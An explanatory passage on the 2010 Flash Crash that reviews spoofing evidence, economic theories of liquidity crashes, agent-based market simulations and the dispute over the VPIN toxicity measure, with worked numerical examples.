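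The explanation can still hold in a weaker form, in which legitimate rules were enough to cause the crash and the deception was incidental. The evidence on the size of Sarao's effect favours this version. On the official figures, the shortage of lasting buyers between 2:32 and 2:45 was about 30,000 contracts, and it came from real sales. Sarao's fake orders did not add to those sales directly. Aldrich and colleagues also consider the unsettled market and the Waddell & Reed sale enough to explain the crash without him.

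His part in the loss of buy orders before the crash is harder to dismiss. More than half of the buy orders in the E-mini disappeared between the early morning and 2:30, and his program was running for much of that time. Worry about Greece is the more obvious cause, and the estimates above suggest that he was a minor one. But those estimates measure changes in price, and buyers can withdraw some of their orders without moving the price.

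Deception also affects how to judge the other traders. A market maker who reduced her buying because she saw far more sell orders than buy orders was acting sensibly, given what she could see. The exchange showed only the total at each price, so she could not tell that up to 29% of the visible sell orders were fake.

The size of Sarao's role also affects the remedy. If spoofing was a major cause, catching spoofers should make another crash much less likely. If it was a minor one, the market would remain about as fragile as before, though prosecutions may still be right because Sarao cheated the people he traded with. Aldrich and colleagues worry that regulators will treat such prosecutions as a substitute for changing how markets work.

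## Economic theory of individually sensible rules and collective collapse

If Sarao's orders were only a minor cause, traders with legitimate aims must have done most of the damage. Economists have developed several theories in which a market crashes even though every trader makes the best choice available to her, despite the expectation that sensible traders would buy when a price falls far below what an asset is worth. These theories cannot prove what happened on 6 May, but one can compare their assumptions with the records. Most of them predate the Flash Crash, so they were not designed to fit it.

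### Sellers who arrive without buyers

Huang and Wang (2008), in *Liquidity and Market Crashes*, asked why a market can have far more sellers than buyers when there is no news. In their model, for every investor who would like to sell, another would like to buy the same amount. Market makers are always present and have no need of their own to trade, but investors must pay a fixed cost to enter the market, which represents the time, research and capital that trading takes. Each investor learns roughly how much she needs to trade and enters only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

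If entry were free, everyone would enter and the orders would cancel out. When entry has a cost, fewer sellers than buyers stay away because sellers have more to gain from entering. An investor who cannot always trade bears some risk, so she wants to own fewer shares, whether she originally needed to buy or to sell.

Suppose two investors each hold 100 shares. A change in their other income gives one as much risk as if she owned 130 shares, and the other as much as if he owned 70. If they could always trade, both would want to return to 100, and each would be 30 away. But because they expect to be stuck with some extra risk, they want only 90, so she is 40 away and he is 20 away. In the model, the benefit of correcting a position grows with the square of the distance, so hers is four times his. If the cost of entering the market lies between the two benefits, she enters and he doesn't.

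The market makers have to buy what a trader sells, and they want a lower price in return. A large imbalance appears only when trading needs are between two extremes, because nobody enters the market when needs are small and everybody enters when they are very large. Huang and Wang therefore predict price drops that are rare, steep and temporary, with few comparable surges. Drops with heavy trading should reverse most strongly.

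The Flash Crash fits this pattern quite well. The small holdings of the HFTs and Market Makers in the E-mini also support the assumption that market makers can hold only a limited amount. Kirilenko and colleagues, who use this model to interpret the crash, contrast it with a 2007 model by Weill, in which market makers start buying only after the price has stopped falling. On 6 May, the HFTs and Market Makers were already accumulating contracts during the fall.

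Two of Huang and Wang's other assumptions fit the Flash Crash badly. They assume that market makers never leave, but many firms did leave on 6 May, at least in shares. They also assume that investors' needs to trade cancel out, but worry about Greece gave many investors a reason to sell at the same time. The Flash Crash therefore does not test their most striking claim, that a market can crash without a shock that affects everyone.

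### Selling plans that nobody can see

Buyers may also be missing because they do not know that anyone will need them. Grossman (1987) made this argument about portfolio insurance, a strategy of limiting losses by selling index futures as the market falls. He presented it in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* in June 1987, four months before the October stock market crash.

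An investor can get protection similar to portfolio insurance from a put option, which is the right to sell at a price fixed in advance. If many investors buy puts, the price of puts rises, and other traders can infer that many people want to sell after a fall. Other traders don't get this warning when the same investors use portfolio insurance, because their plans stay private.

Grossman's model has three dates. At the first, an unknown fraction of investors adopt portfolio insurance, and "market timers", who profit by buying after temporary falls and selling after temporary rises, decide how much capital to keep available. They must decide this early because they cannot quickly withdraw capital invested elsewhere, such as a pension fund's money in mortgages. At the second date, news arrives and the insured investors trade. At the third, the price returns to the level that fundamentals justify.

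The market timers would keep more capital available if they knew that many investors had adopted portfolio insurance. Since they don't know, they reasonably prepare for an average case. Suppose planned sales after bad news are equally likely to be $2 billion or $10 billion, and the market timers keep enough capital to buy $6 billion. If the sales are $10 billion, there are no ready buyers for the last $4 billion, and the price falls too far.

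The records of 6 May support the assumption of hidden plans. Other traders could not look up Waddell & Reed's plan to sell 75,000 contracts. The VIX, which is based on the prices of traded options, had risen during the day, but nobody could have worked out from it that one firm was about to make such a large sale. Stop-loss orders are similar to portfolio insurance because they turn a fall in price into further sales, but the Sell Algorithm was not portfolio insurance, because it ignored the price.

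Grossman also describes "sunshine trading", in which a broker announces a large order in advance so that buyers have time to gather. This is risky for the seller because others may sell first, so keeping the order secret can be sensible for the seller and still leave the market unprepared.

More recently, Cespa and Vives studied markets where traders cannot see the total flow of orders. They conclude that illiquidity can then become self-reinforcing, according to IESE (2026), the business school where Vives works. In *Market opacity and fragility* (2025), they find that total welfare rises if traders can see more of the order flow, or if more dealers are in the market at all times. The E-mini fits their starting point because its order book is anonymous and only partly visible. But the spoofing case suggests a limit to making orders more visible, because Sarao's orders misled people by being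 visible to everybody.

### Losses and borrowed money

Traders in the market who want to buy may still be unable to pay. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen model speculators who act as market makers and borrow most of the money for their purchases. They must cover the rest, called the margin, with their own capital, so the total margin on their positions cannot exceed that capital.

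This can lead to two spirals. In the loss spiral, speculators who own the asset lose capital when its price falls, so they have to sell some of it, which lowers the price again. In the margin spiral, lenders demand more margin after a fall, so speculators have to sell even if they have lost nothing.

A lender who sees only that the price has dropped cannot rule out bad news as the cause, so he treats the drop as a sign of higher risk and asks for a larger margin. If he knew that the price had dropped only because buyers were scarce, he could safely accept a smaller margin, since the price would probably recover.

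In one numerical example, a share is worth 120, its last price was 130, and customers want to sell 30 shares to speculators who have capital of 900. The margin per share is approximately 2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × the size of the price change from 130). At a price of 120, the margin is about 30, so the speculators can afford roughly all 30 shares. If the price falls to 110, the margin rises to about 37, and the same capital pays for only 24 shares. The customers still want to sell most of their 30 shares, so the price keeps falling.

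The price settles at about 94, because after a drop that large the lenders start to suspect a temporary shortage of buyers and become less strict. The share can therefore have a stable price of either 120 or 94, although its value is 120 in both cases. If the speculators first lose 150 of their 900 on other business, the price of 120 is no longer possible.

The margin spiral does not explain the crash of 6 May well. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that the margin on an S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 in October 1987, but the rise took days. The Flash Crash was probably too quick for lenders to change their terms.

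The loss spiral can run much faster, because a firm's own loss limit can stop its program within a fraction of a second. Market makers in shares told investigators about such limits, and the slower Market Makers in the E-mini lost money during the crash. Neither spiral explains the selling by HFTs very well, because the HFTs seem to have made money that day and kept their holdings within the usual range.

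### Illiquidity that spreads between assets

Cespa and Foucault (2014), in *Illiquidity Contagion and Liquidity Crashes*, describe a way for illiquidity to spread between assets that does not depend on anyone's losses. Dealers in one asset often learn about its value from the price of another. A market maker in shares, for instance, may watch the E-mini's price for news about the economy. But the E-mini's price also moves for reasons unrelated to news, such as one investor's large sale, and these temporary movements are bigger when the E-mini is illiquid.

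Suppose nine-tenths of a fall in the E-mini normally reflects news. If the E-mini drops by 1%, a market maker in shares can lower her prices by about 0.9% and go on trading. If the E-mini becomes so thin that only half of a fall reflects news, she is much less sure what her shares are worth, so she trades less or charges more for the risk. Her shares' prices then become less informative, so E-mini dealers who were learning from them also become less certain and trade less, which makes the E-mini thinner still. Cespa and Foucault show that this loop can turn a small drop in one asset's liquidity into what they call a "liquidity crash".

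Albagli (2011), in *Learning from Prices, Liquidity Spillovers, and Market Segmentation*, discussed an earlier version of Cespa and Foucault's model. He considered the link through information new because most previous theories had relied on traders' wealth and risk tolerance. In the model, even a well-funded dealer would withdraw if she could no longer judge the value of what she traded, so extra capital alone would not bring her back.

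The loop requires enough dealers to watch other prices. *Learning from Prices*, the earlier version by Cespa and Foucault, found that the effect can otherwise reverse. Dealers who do not watch the E-mini trade cautiously to avoid being exploited by those who do. If the E-mini's price becomes less informative, their disadvantage shrinks and they can trade more freely.

The condition probably held on 6 May, since many firms had programs that tracked a broad index product while trading thousands of shares. Cespa and Foucault themselves applied their theory to the crash. According to the trade publication The Trade, they think modern technology makes markets both more liquid and more vulnerable because it can process data from so many sources. The damage to share ETFs also fits the theory well, because market makers valued each fund from the prices of the shares it held.

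The records are less clear about whether dealers were learning from prices as the model assumes. Many programs stopped after an abnormal move in the index, without estimating whether it reflected news. The model also does not easily explain why some shares collapsed after the E-mini had begun to recover, when the E-mini's price should have become a better guide. The slow restart of paused programs explains this better.

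### Risk that traders create by reacting

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous risk*, distinguish between shocks that come from outside a market and shocks that the market itself generates and amplifies. They call the second kind endogenous risk and argue that it does the most damage. Their examples are the crash of 1987, the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, and the dollar's sudden fall against the yen that October.

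Danielsson (2024), in *Endogenous Risk*, compares this kind of collapse to people walking on a bridge that moves. Each person adjusts her stance to keep her balance, which pushes the bridge a little further, so everyone has to adjust again. Each adjustment is sensible, because without it the person might fall. The bridge sways badly because everyone responds to the same movement at the same time.

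Danielsson explains that prices reflect the value of an asset but also force people to act. A 5% fall might attract a long-term investor who thinks the asset has become cheap, while a firm that reaches its loss limit has to sell. The fall tends to correct itself if most participants are long-term investors, and to continue if most have loss limits.

The interviews with trading firms support the assumption of shared reactions. But endogenous risk is a broad idea, because almost any large price move involves some reaction to earlier prices. It is useful as an explanation only with a specific rule and some indication of how strong the feedback is. Two simple examples with invented numbers show why the strength matters.

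### Illustration 1: a seller who follows volume

Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, as the Sell Algorithm aimed to do. Other traders would exchange B contracts a minute without it. Each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in total, including the sale itself. If the buyer keeps the contract, m is 1. If traders pass it on seven more times, m is 8. The volume in each minute is then:

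V = B + m × 0.09 × (last minute's V)

If volume becomes steady, this minute's V equals last minute's, so V = B / (1 − 0.09m). Suppose B and the volume in the minute before the sale begins are both 20,000, and the program has 75,000 contracts to sell.

| m | Steady sales per minute | Time to sell everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,980 | About 38 minutes |
| 8 | About 6,430 | About 14 minutes |
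| 12 | No steady level | About 8 minutes |

The program follows the same rule in every row. It sells more than three times as fast in the second row as in the first only because other traders trade its contracts among themselves. Above m = 11.1, each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one more in the next minute, and volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. A firm that had tested the program only when m was close to 1 would have no reason to expect this.

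Volume and sales rose together in the trading records, but one cannot infer the value of m from that alone. If m were 1 and other traders exchanged 65,000 contracts a minute for reasons of their own, the program would settle at the same 6,430 sales a minute as in the second row. Traders had many other reasons to trade heavily that afternoon, so rapid sales alone are weak evidence of a strong feedback loop. The equation also leaves out the price, so one cannot use it to calculate how far the market would fall.

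### Illustration 2: ten market makers

A second example uses numbers to show how one market maker's pause leads to the next. In it, ten market makers share a flow of sell orders equally. Each quits when her share exceeds her limit, and the ten limits are 10.5, 11, 12, 13.5, 15.5, 18, 22, 28, 40 and 90.

With a flow of 104, each market maker receives 10.4 and all ten stay. With a flow of 106, each receives 10.6, which is slightly too much for the most cautious one. She quits, and the other nine have to share the whole flow:

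| Market makers left | Share of each | Lowest limit among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 11.8 | 11 |
| 8 | 13.3 | 12 |
| 7 | 15.1 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 17.7 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 21.2 | 18 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 22 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 28 |
| 2 | 53 | 40 |
| 1 | 106 | 90 |

In every row some buyer's share exceeds her limit, so an increase of less than 2% in the flow eventually makes all ten quit. Someone who looked only at the size of the increase would probably search for a much bigger cause for their exit.

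The ten market makers' limits add up to 260.5, far more capacity than they needed. They failed because the most cautious one quit completely. If she had stayed and taken only 10.5, the other nine would have received about 10.6 each, which is below all of their limits. This difference between cutting back and quitting matters because on 6 May some firms reduced the amounts they offered to trade while others stopped altogether.

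The market can also collapse without any increase in the flow. At a flow of 104, all ten market makers can handle their share, but if the most cautious one quits because of a false alarm in her data, the other nine receive 11.6 each and the same sequence begins. The collapse is then hard to reverse. If the market makers return one at a time, starting with the one who has the highest limit, the flow must fall to 80 before all ten are back. If they all return at the same moment, they can handle 104 again, which is one reason a common restart might help after a halt.

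The limits in this example were chosen so that each departure causes the next. If one market maker could handle 110, she would stay and the sequence would stop. Nobody has published the limits of the firms that traded on 6 May, so we don't know how closely they resembled these. The example shows that such a cascade can happen even when everyone behaves reasonably, but not that one happened that day.

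### The cost to everyone else

When the most cautious market maker quits at a flow of 106, she avoids a position slightly above her limit. But the remaining market makers then receive more orders than they want, and investors who need to sell get worse prices or find no buyer at all. She bears none of these costs, so she has no reason to take them into account. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the usual example is a factory that pollutes a river without paying the people downstream.

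A companion paper, *Market Liquidity, Asset Prices and Welfare* (Huang and Wang, 2008), studies the same problem in terms of a benefit that traders provide without being fully paid for it. In its model, traders can pay in advance to be in the market at all times, as market makers do, or wait and pay only if they need to trade. Each trader who is present makes it easier for others to trade, but bears the full cost of being there and receives only part of the benefit, so too few choose to be present.

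In one of their examples, becoming a market maker in advance costs 0.20, and entering later costs between 0.13 and 0.20. Forcing everyone to pay the 0.20 in advance makes them all better off, even though each could have waited and paid less.

Cheaper late entry can also do harm, because it gives people less reason to become market makers in advance. With the advance cost still at 0.20, people are better off when late entry costs 0.60 than when it costs 0.30. Likewise, buyers who rush in after a crash help the market at the time, but if market makers expect them to take much of the profit, fewer firms will find it worthwhile to be in the market when the selling starts.

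Huang and Wang suggest that one could view rules on designated market makers as forced participation. Stub quotes on some share exchanges show that a formal duty can achieve little. A duty would have to cover prices and quantities to provide the benefit in the model.

It would also have drawbacks that the model leaves out. In the model, traders can always trust their price data, and exchanges never cancel half of a hedged trade. A firm that had to keep buying despite such risks could fail, and it would then be gone from the market for much longer than an afternoon. Firms might also refuse to become market makers, or charge more on ordinary days to cover the risk.

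The external cost of withdrawal on 6 May was also smaller than the sellers' losses, which were mostly transfers to buyers. If an investor sold a $40 share for $30 and the price soon returned to $40, the buyer gained the $10 that the seller lost. The loss to society came from effects such as hedges that investors could not make in time and a reluctance to trade afterwards, which are much harder to measure.

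Better information would not remove this externality. A market maker who understood that her departure might empty the order book would still bear the whole risk of staying, while other traders got most of the benefit. She might even leave sooner if she expected other market makers to follow.

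## Simulated markets

Nobody can rerun 6 May without the Sell Algorithm to see whether prices still collapse, but researchers can run that experiment in an artificial market. In an agent-based model, a computer runs hundreds or thousands of small programs, called agents, which follow fixed rules to send orders to a simulated order book, and the price comes from matching those orders. Researchers can remove the large seller or the fast traders, or change one inventory limit, and run the same afternoon another hundred times.

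Many of these agents are very simple. "Zero-intelligence" agents choose the price and size of their orders at random from a range typical of their type, without forecasting or learning. Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) deliberately used such agents in *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future*. They argue that if agents can learn, one cannot tell whether a result comes from the interaction between traders or from the modeller's choice of learning method.

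### An artificial E-mini market

Hayes and colleagues used order data from the CFTC, and the trader groups from the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, to define six classes of agents:

| Class | Traders | Average time between orders | Largest position, contracts | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small traders | 6,880 | 2 hours | 30 | 1% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,268 | 1 minute | No limit | 9% |
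| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 1 minute | No limit | 9% |
| Market makers | 176 | 20 seconds | 120 | 10% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 2 minutes | 120 | 33% |
| HFTs | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 3,000 | 38% |

The simulated HFTs also become more likely to buy when the order book contains more buy orders than sell orders. To save computing time, the modellers ran the market at 1/32 of its real size. Reducing the number of HFTs by the same factor would have left only half of one, so they used several slower ones instead.

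The experiment tested a proposed rule that would stop traders from cancelling or changing a new order for up to 1.25 seconds. It did not involve a crash. The longer the minimum time, the less the price moved from minute to minute. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed slightly in the simulation, although trading firms had warned that such a rule would widen it. Trades became less frequent.

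The result depends heavily on the simplification that each agent could have only one order in the book at a time. An HFT that could not cancel an order therefore could not place another, so the rule slowed the HFTs down directly. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that real HFTs generally have several orders on both sides of the book. They also assumed that traders would keep their old strategies under the new rule, though they thought this unlikely in practice.

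*An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) applied the same kind of model to the Flash Crash. The simulated price crashed, but too gradually. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* rebuilt the model and attributed the gradual fall to a rule that made every agent place its orders within ten ticks of the best price, which ruled out stub quotes. When small traders were allowed to place orders up to 1,000 ticks away, the crash became steeper and more realistic. The size of this effect is surprising, because small traders do about 1% of the trading.

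The rebuilt model also limits each HFT's position to 120 contracts. Hayes and colleagues set the limit at 3,000, although both models are based on the same study of the same traders. Sixteen HFTs could therefore hold at most 1,920 contracts between them in the rebuilt model, compared with 48,000 under the higher limit. The real HFTs' combined holding peaked at about 4,000 on 6 May.

### The afternoon with a large seller

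In *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) tried to recreate the crash in much more detail, with time steps of a tenth of a second. In their model, fundamental traders buy when the price is below the contract's value and sell when it is above. Momentum traders follow recent price moves, and noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers offer both to buy and to sell until they reach an inventory limit. Then they cancel their quotes, sell aggressively until their holding is back at a safe level, and stop trading for a while.

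The modellers first adjusted these agents until the simulated price moved much as the E-mini had on the morning of 6 May. They then added a seller that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. To get a realistic crash, they also tuned the market makers' inventory limit, how often fundamental traders could act, and the seller's other settings.

The simulated seller starts at 2:30 with 120,000 contracts, 60% more than Waddell & Reed sold. For almost eleven minutes the market makers absorb the selling, and the price drops by 2.6%. At 2:40:50 many of them reach their limits and begin to sell as well. Their sales push other market makers over their limits, and the price falls a further 4.2% in a minute and a half, to 1,053.5, compared with a real low of 1,056. For about half a minute there are no buy orders at all. Eventually the price is so low that the fundamental traders buy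 more than everyone else is selling, and the price recovers while the large seller is still selling.

This recovery happens without any trading halt, but the simulated fundamental traders use information that nobody had on 6 May. The modellers estimated the contract's "true" value by smoothing the day's actual prices, including those after the recovery. The simulated traders therefore buy with good information that the fall is temporary, while real investors had to consider that Europe might be in serious trouble.

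Gao and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and measured how far the price fell. Raising the seller's share of volume deepened the crash until the share reached about 5%. Above that, the fundamental traders bought the remaining contracts at roughly the same low price however fast the seller sold. In this model, cutting the real program's share from 9% to 6% would have reduced the price fall very little.

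Raising the inventory limit made the crash worse until each market maker could hold about 8,000 contracts, because market makers bought more at first and had more to sell later. Above that level, raising the limit made the crash milder, and with no limits there was no crash. Gao and colleagues think real market makers are in the range where higher limits do harm. Each might consider his own limit "proper", they write, although the limits together produce a crash. They suggest regulators could cap the inventories of high-frequency market makers. A cap might also make it harder for ordinary investors to sell on a normal day, but the experiment measured only the depth of the crash.

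The third setting was the speed of the fundamental traders. In the standard version, each can act at most once every ten seconds, while a market maker can act ten times a second. When the modellers sped up the fundamental traders to match the market makers, the crash shrank to a small dip. They read this as indirect evidence that high-frequency trading is an important factor. But they had not changed the market makers' speed, so the result is at least as good evidence that crashes happen when long-term buyers are slow.

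Gao and colleagues also simulated much smaller crashes. They replaced the large seller with two traders who occasionally send a burst of orders in one direction, and they used fewer market makers to make the order book thinner. The inventory limit still affected how often prices crashed and how far, but the speed of the fundamental traders no longer had an obvious effect.

### Crashes without a large seller

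*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market that can crash without a large order. It has 10,000 slow traders, who either buy what looks cheap or follow the recent trend, depending on which has been more profitable. It also has 100 fast traders, each with a threshold between 0 and 20%. A fast trader trades only when the last price change exceeded its threshold, and then buys or sells with equal probability.

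The modellers ran this market 50 times for 1,200 one-minute sessions. They counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within half an hour. The market averaged 8.8 crashes per run with the fast traders and had none without them.

Fast traders who toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell can cause a crash, because a small group of them can easily end up on the same side. After a price change of 1%, about five of the 100 fast traders are active, and the chance that at least four of the five sell is 19%. If the price then drops by 5%, about 25 are active, and the chance that at least 20 of them sell is only 0.2%. A small price change can therefore lead to one-sided selling, and a crash then activates enough fast traders to balance the market again.

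Jacob Leal and colleagues also varied how long the fast traders' unfilled orders stayed in the book:

| Minutes before cancellation | Flash crashes per run | Average length in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 24.0 |

Slower cancellation made crashes rarer but longer, because old orders at crash prices stayed in the book and delayed the recovery. The market still spent less time in crashes overall, roughly 24 minutes per run instead of 124. This agrees with Hayes and colleagues' finding on a minimum order life, though in both models the fast traders cannot respond to slower cancellation by offering less.

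The finding that crashes need fast traders is weaker than it looks, because the model defines each session's price as the highest price at which anyone traded in that minute. A few trades at a high price therefore prevent a recorded fall, and the recorded price drops sharply only when nearly all the fast traders sell. A model that used the last trade instead might well produce a different number of crashes.

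The simulated crashes also have a wide gap between the best buying and selling prices, while in the real E-mini that gap stayed at one tick for most of the hour. The model leaves out how real HFTs traded in the direction of price moves and then reduced their holdings.

### How a crash spreads between funds

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* first simulates a single seller 100 times for each of 77 combinations of order size and pace. At any given pace, crashes almost never happened below a certain order size. In the model, two sellers who each send an order every 20 seconds have exactly the same effect as one who sends an order of that size every 10 seconds. A pace that is safe for one seller can therefore cause a crash if a second seller independently chooses the same pace.

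The second part of the model links many assets through investment funds that borrow to buy them. Most earlier models of this kind assumed that each sale lowers the price by a fixed amount or percentage. In this model, every asset has its own order book, so a sale can lower the price much more when buyers are scarce.

Suppose a fund has $1 million of its own and borrows $4 million, so its loan is four times its capital. If its $5 million of shares fall by 3.3%, it loses about $167,000, and the loan is now 4.8 times the remaining capital. At the model's most generous setting, the bank then demands that the fund return to its original ratio. The fund has no spare cash, so it has to sell about 14% of its shares, or more if its own sales lower the price. At the strictest setting, a fall of 0.02% triggers the demand.

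The fund sells some of everything it owns, which lowers the prices of shares unrelated to the original shock, and other funds that own those shares may have to sell too. The modellers found that the danger depends strongly on how banks and funds manage borrowing and on which funds own the same assets. In some circumstances similar portfolios made the system more stable, although one would usually expect them to make it more fragile. The results also suggest that precautions taken before a crash may work better than intervention once it is spreading.

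This model is probably more useful for understanding future crashes than for explaining 6 May. To keep it simple, the modellers assumed a single exchange and left out the futures and ETFs that link assets. The official account relies on those links, not on banks demanding repayment within minutes. The modellers mention a 2015 model by Torii and others that is closer to the real events, in which a shock to one share reaches others through an index future.

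### Halts in a simulation

Some modellers have added trading halts to their simulated markets. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Frank Westerhoff in which halts limited both crashes and upward spikes. According to Gao and colleagues, Brewer and others simulated a crash in 2013 by placing one extremely large order, and found that either pausing trading or switching to an auction could reduce the damage.

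The rebuilt E-mini model pauses trading for five seconds when the price falls by 1.3% within a second, but it still produces crashes. One reason may be that the price can fall 5% in five minutes without ever falling 1.3% in a single second.

A halt is also unusually likely to work on zero-intelligence agents. Their rules do not include fear, doubts about the data or a need to consult a risk manager, so they keep sending orders at their normal rate and a pause will almost always refill the order book. Real traders might use the same five seconds to cancel more orders, and the model provides no evidence of whether they would.

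### What the models can prove

In these models, simple trading rules with legitimate purposes are enough to produce a crash without any trader deceiving others, whether or not there is one very large sale. This makes it harder to argue that a manipulator must have been behind the events of 6 May. It does not show that these particular rules caused the crash, because quite different models produce similar prices.

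*Liquidity Withdrawal and the 'Flash Crash' on May 6, 2010* describes a simulation built on the five explanations in the regulators' preliminary report. The overall statistics of its simulated prices are reasonably close to those of the E-mini's second-by-second prices between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. The model by Gao and colleagues also resembles the real prices well, using a seller and market makers tuned to produce that resemblance. A similar price path is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation of the crash.

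Modellers usually also check whether their market behaves realistically on normal days. Real prices have more extreme moves than a bell curve predicts, for example, and large moves tend to follow other large moves. Jacob Leal and colleagues reproduced these patterns both with fast traders, when crashes were frequent, and without them, when there were none.

The definition of a crash varies between models. Jacob Leal and colleagues require a 5% fall followed by a recovery, while the rebuilt E-mini model counts any 5% fall within five minutes, with or without a recovery. A 2014 model by Vuorenmaa and Wang, in which a feedback loop between HFTs and a large seller causes the crash, requires a 10% fall. The E-mini did not meet that threshold on 6 May, when its lowest price was about 9% below the previous day's close.

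Reproducing which traders bought and sold is a harder test for a simulation. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, the market makers build up very large holdings during the first eleven minutes, while the fundamental traders' holdings barely change. In the real market, fundamental buyers bought heavily during the fall, while the HFTs' holdings stayed small. The simulated price falls mainly because the market makers sell off their excess holdings. The real HFTs also sold to reduce their holdings, but they had far less to sell, so this mechanism probably explains less of the real fall than of the simulated one.

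## Whether any trader could have recognised the cascade

In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, the buyers who end the crash know roughly what the E-mini is worth. Real traders had to judge whether the price was falling because of bad news or because buyers had left the market, using prices, volumes and a partial view of the order book.

"Recognising the cascade" could mean any of four things:

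- noticing that the price was falling abnormally fast
- knowing that neither news nor faulty data explained the fall
- knowing how much one's own trading contributed to it
- knowing an action that would help

Almost everyone noticed that the fall was abnormal. Many trading programs were set to stop when prices moved too fast, and they did so within seconds. The other kinds of knowledge were much harder to get.

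### What the data feed showed

The E-mini order book was anonymous, and traders could see only its ten nearest price levels, though buyers could place orders at much lower prices. The buy orders visible at 2:40 were worth less than a tenth of what the full book had held ten minutes earlier.

Traders could see only the orders near the current price, and these held up while total depth collapsed, probably because market makers kept moving a few orders along with the price. A trader who saw 300 contracts at each of the ten visible levels could not tell whether buyers wanted another 40,000 contracts at lower prices or none at all.

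Volume was misleading too. On the market data feed, the HFTs' hot-potato burst of 27,000 contracts looked much the same as pension funds buying 27,000 contracts to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues could distinguish the two only because their data identified the account on each side of every trade.

### Ruling out bad data and news

A firm could rule out bad data fairly quickly, at least for the market as a whole. The E-mini and SPY trade on different exchanges in different cities, so an error in one exchange's feed cannot explain a 3% fall in both. A program can compare the two prices in a fraction of a second. The same check is less useful for a single share, because if one exchange shows $40 and another $30, the lower price might be an error or a real trade on an exchange that has lost its buyers.

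News is harder to rule out, because people who learn something early may trade before the newswires report it. A trader who checked gold, the euro and the cost of insuring Greek debt at 2:43 would also have had good reason to believe there was bad news from Europe.

A trader could have been fairly sure, and right, that the fall was temporary and still have had no reason to buy. Suppose she thought there was an 80% chance that the fall was temporary and the price would rise by 5%, and a 20% chance that a catastrophe had happened and the price would fall another 20%. Her expected profit from buying would be 0.8 × 5% − 0.2 × 20%, which is zero.

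### A proposed warning: VPIN

Some economists think traders could have had a warning well before 2:41. *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) argued that order flow had become increasingly "toxic" in the hours and days before the crash. Order flow is toxic for a market maker when the people trading with her know more than she does, so she tends to buy just before the price falls and sell just before it rises. She can observe whether most of them are trading in the same direction, even though she cannot observe what they know.

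Their measure is the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading, or VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, explain how to calculate the original version:

1. Add up the contracts traded in each minute. If the price rose during the minute, count all of them as purchases. If it fell, count them all as sales. If it did not change, use the previous minute's label.
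2. Divide the trading into "buckets" of 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume. A bucket might take half an hour to fill on a quiet morning and less than a minute in a crash.
3. For each bucket, take the difference between purchases and sales, ignore its sign, and divide it by 40,000.
4. Average the results for the last 50 buckets.

As a formula:

VPIN = (1/50) × Σ |Bᵢ − Sᵢ| / 40,000

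Here Bᵢ and Sᵢ are the contracts in bucket i that count as purchases and sales. Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so the labels are meant to show which side was aggressive. With three invented buckets instead of 50, the calculation looks like this:

| Bucket | Purchases | Sales | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 0.50 |

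The average is about 0.37. The heavy selling in bucket 2 and the heavy buying in bucket 3 both raise VPIN, although they would cancel out if the formula kept the sign.

On 6 May, VPIN rose from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. According to Easley and colleagues, it was in the top 10% of its past values by 11:55 a.m. and in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the Sell Algorithm started, it was at its highest level in the E-mini's history. López de Prado told Bloomberg that VPIN could have given two hours' notice that trouble was likely. If so, a trader could have known that the market was fragile without knowing about the big sale or seeing the whole order book.

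### When VPIN reached its peak

Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated VPIN from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010. They also found that it rose steadily on 6 May, but it reached its record high only after the crash was over. VPIN had been above 0.53 on 26 earlier days in their data, or roughly once a month.

They also found that VPIN depends on where the count starts. If the first bucket begins 100 contracts later, every later bucket shifts too, and different minutes are grouped together. They calculated VPIN for 6 May from 400 different starting points. Just before the crash, these versions ranged from about 0.52 to 0.56, and none was at a record high.

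Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that the critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". By then they preferred a revised VPIN, introduced in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012). It divides each minute's volume between purchases and sales according to the size of the price change, rather than giving the whole minute one label. After a large rise it counts nearly all the volume as purchases, and after a tiny rise only slightly more than half. They also argued that isolated higher readings in the past did not matter, because VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash.

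The complaint about methodology is not very convincing, since the original claim about 6 May used the original version and the critics had tested both. The point about an hour of high readings is better, because a brief spike is easier to dismiss as noise. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), who circulated their answer before the reply appeared in print, checked this too:

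| | Original VPIN | Revised VPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings below the level at 1:30 | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Share of all readings below the level at 2:30 | 98.5% | 94.7% |
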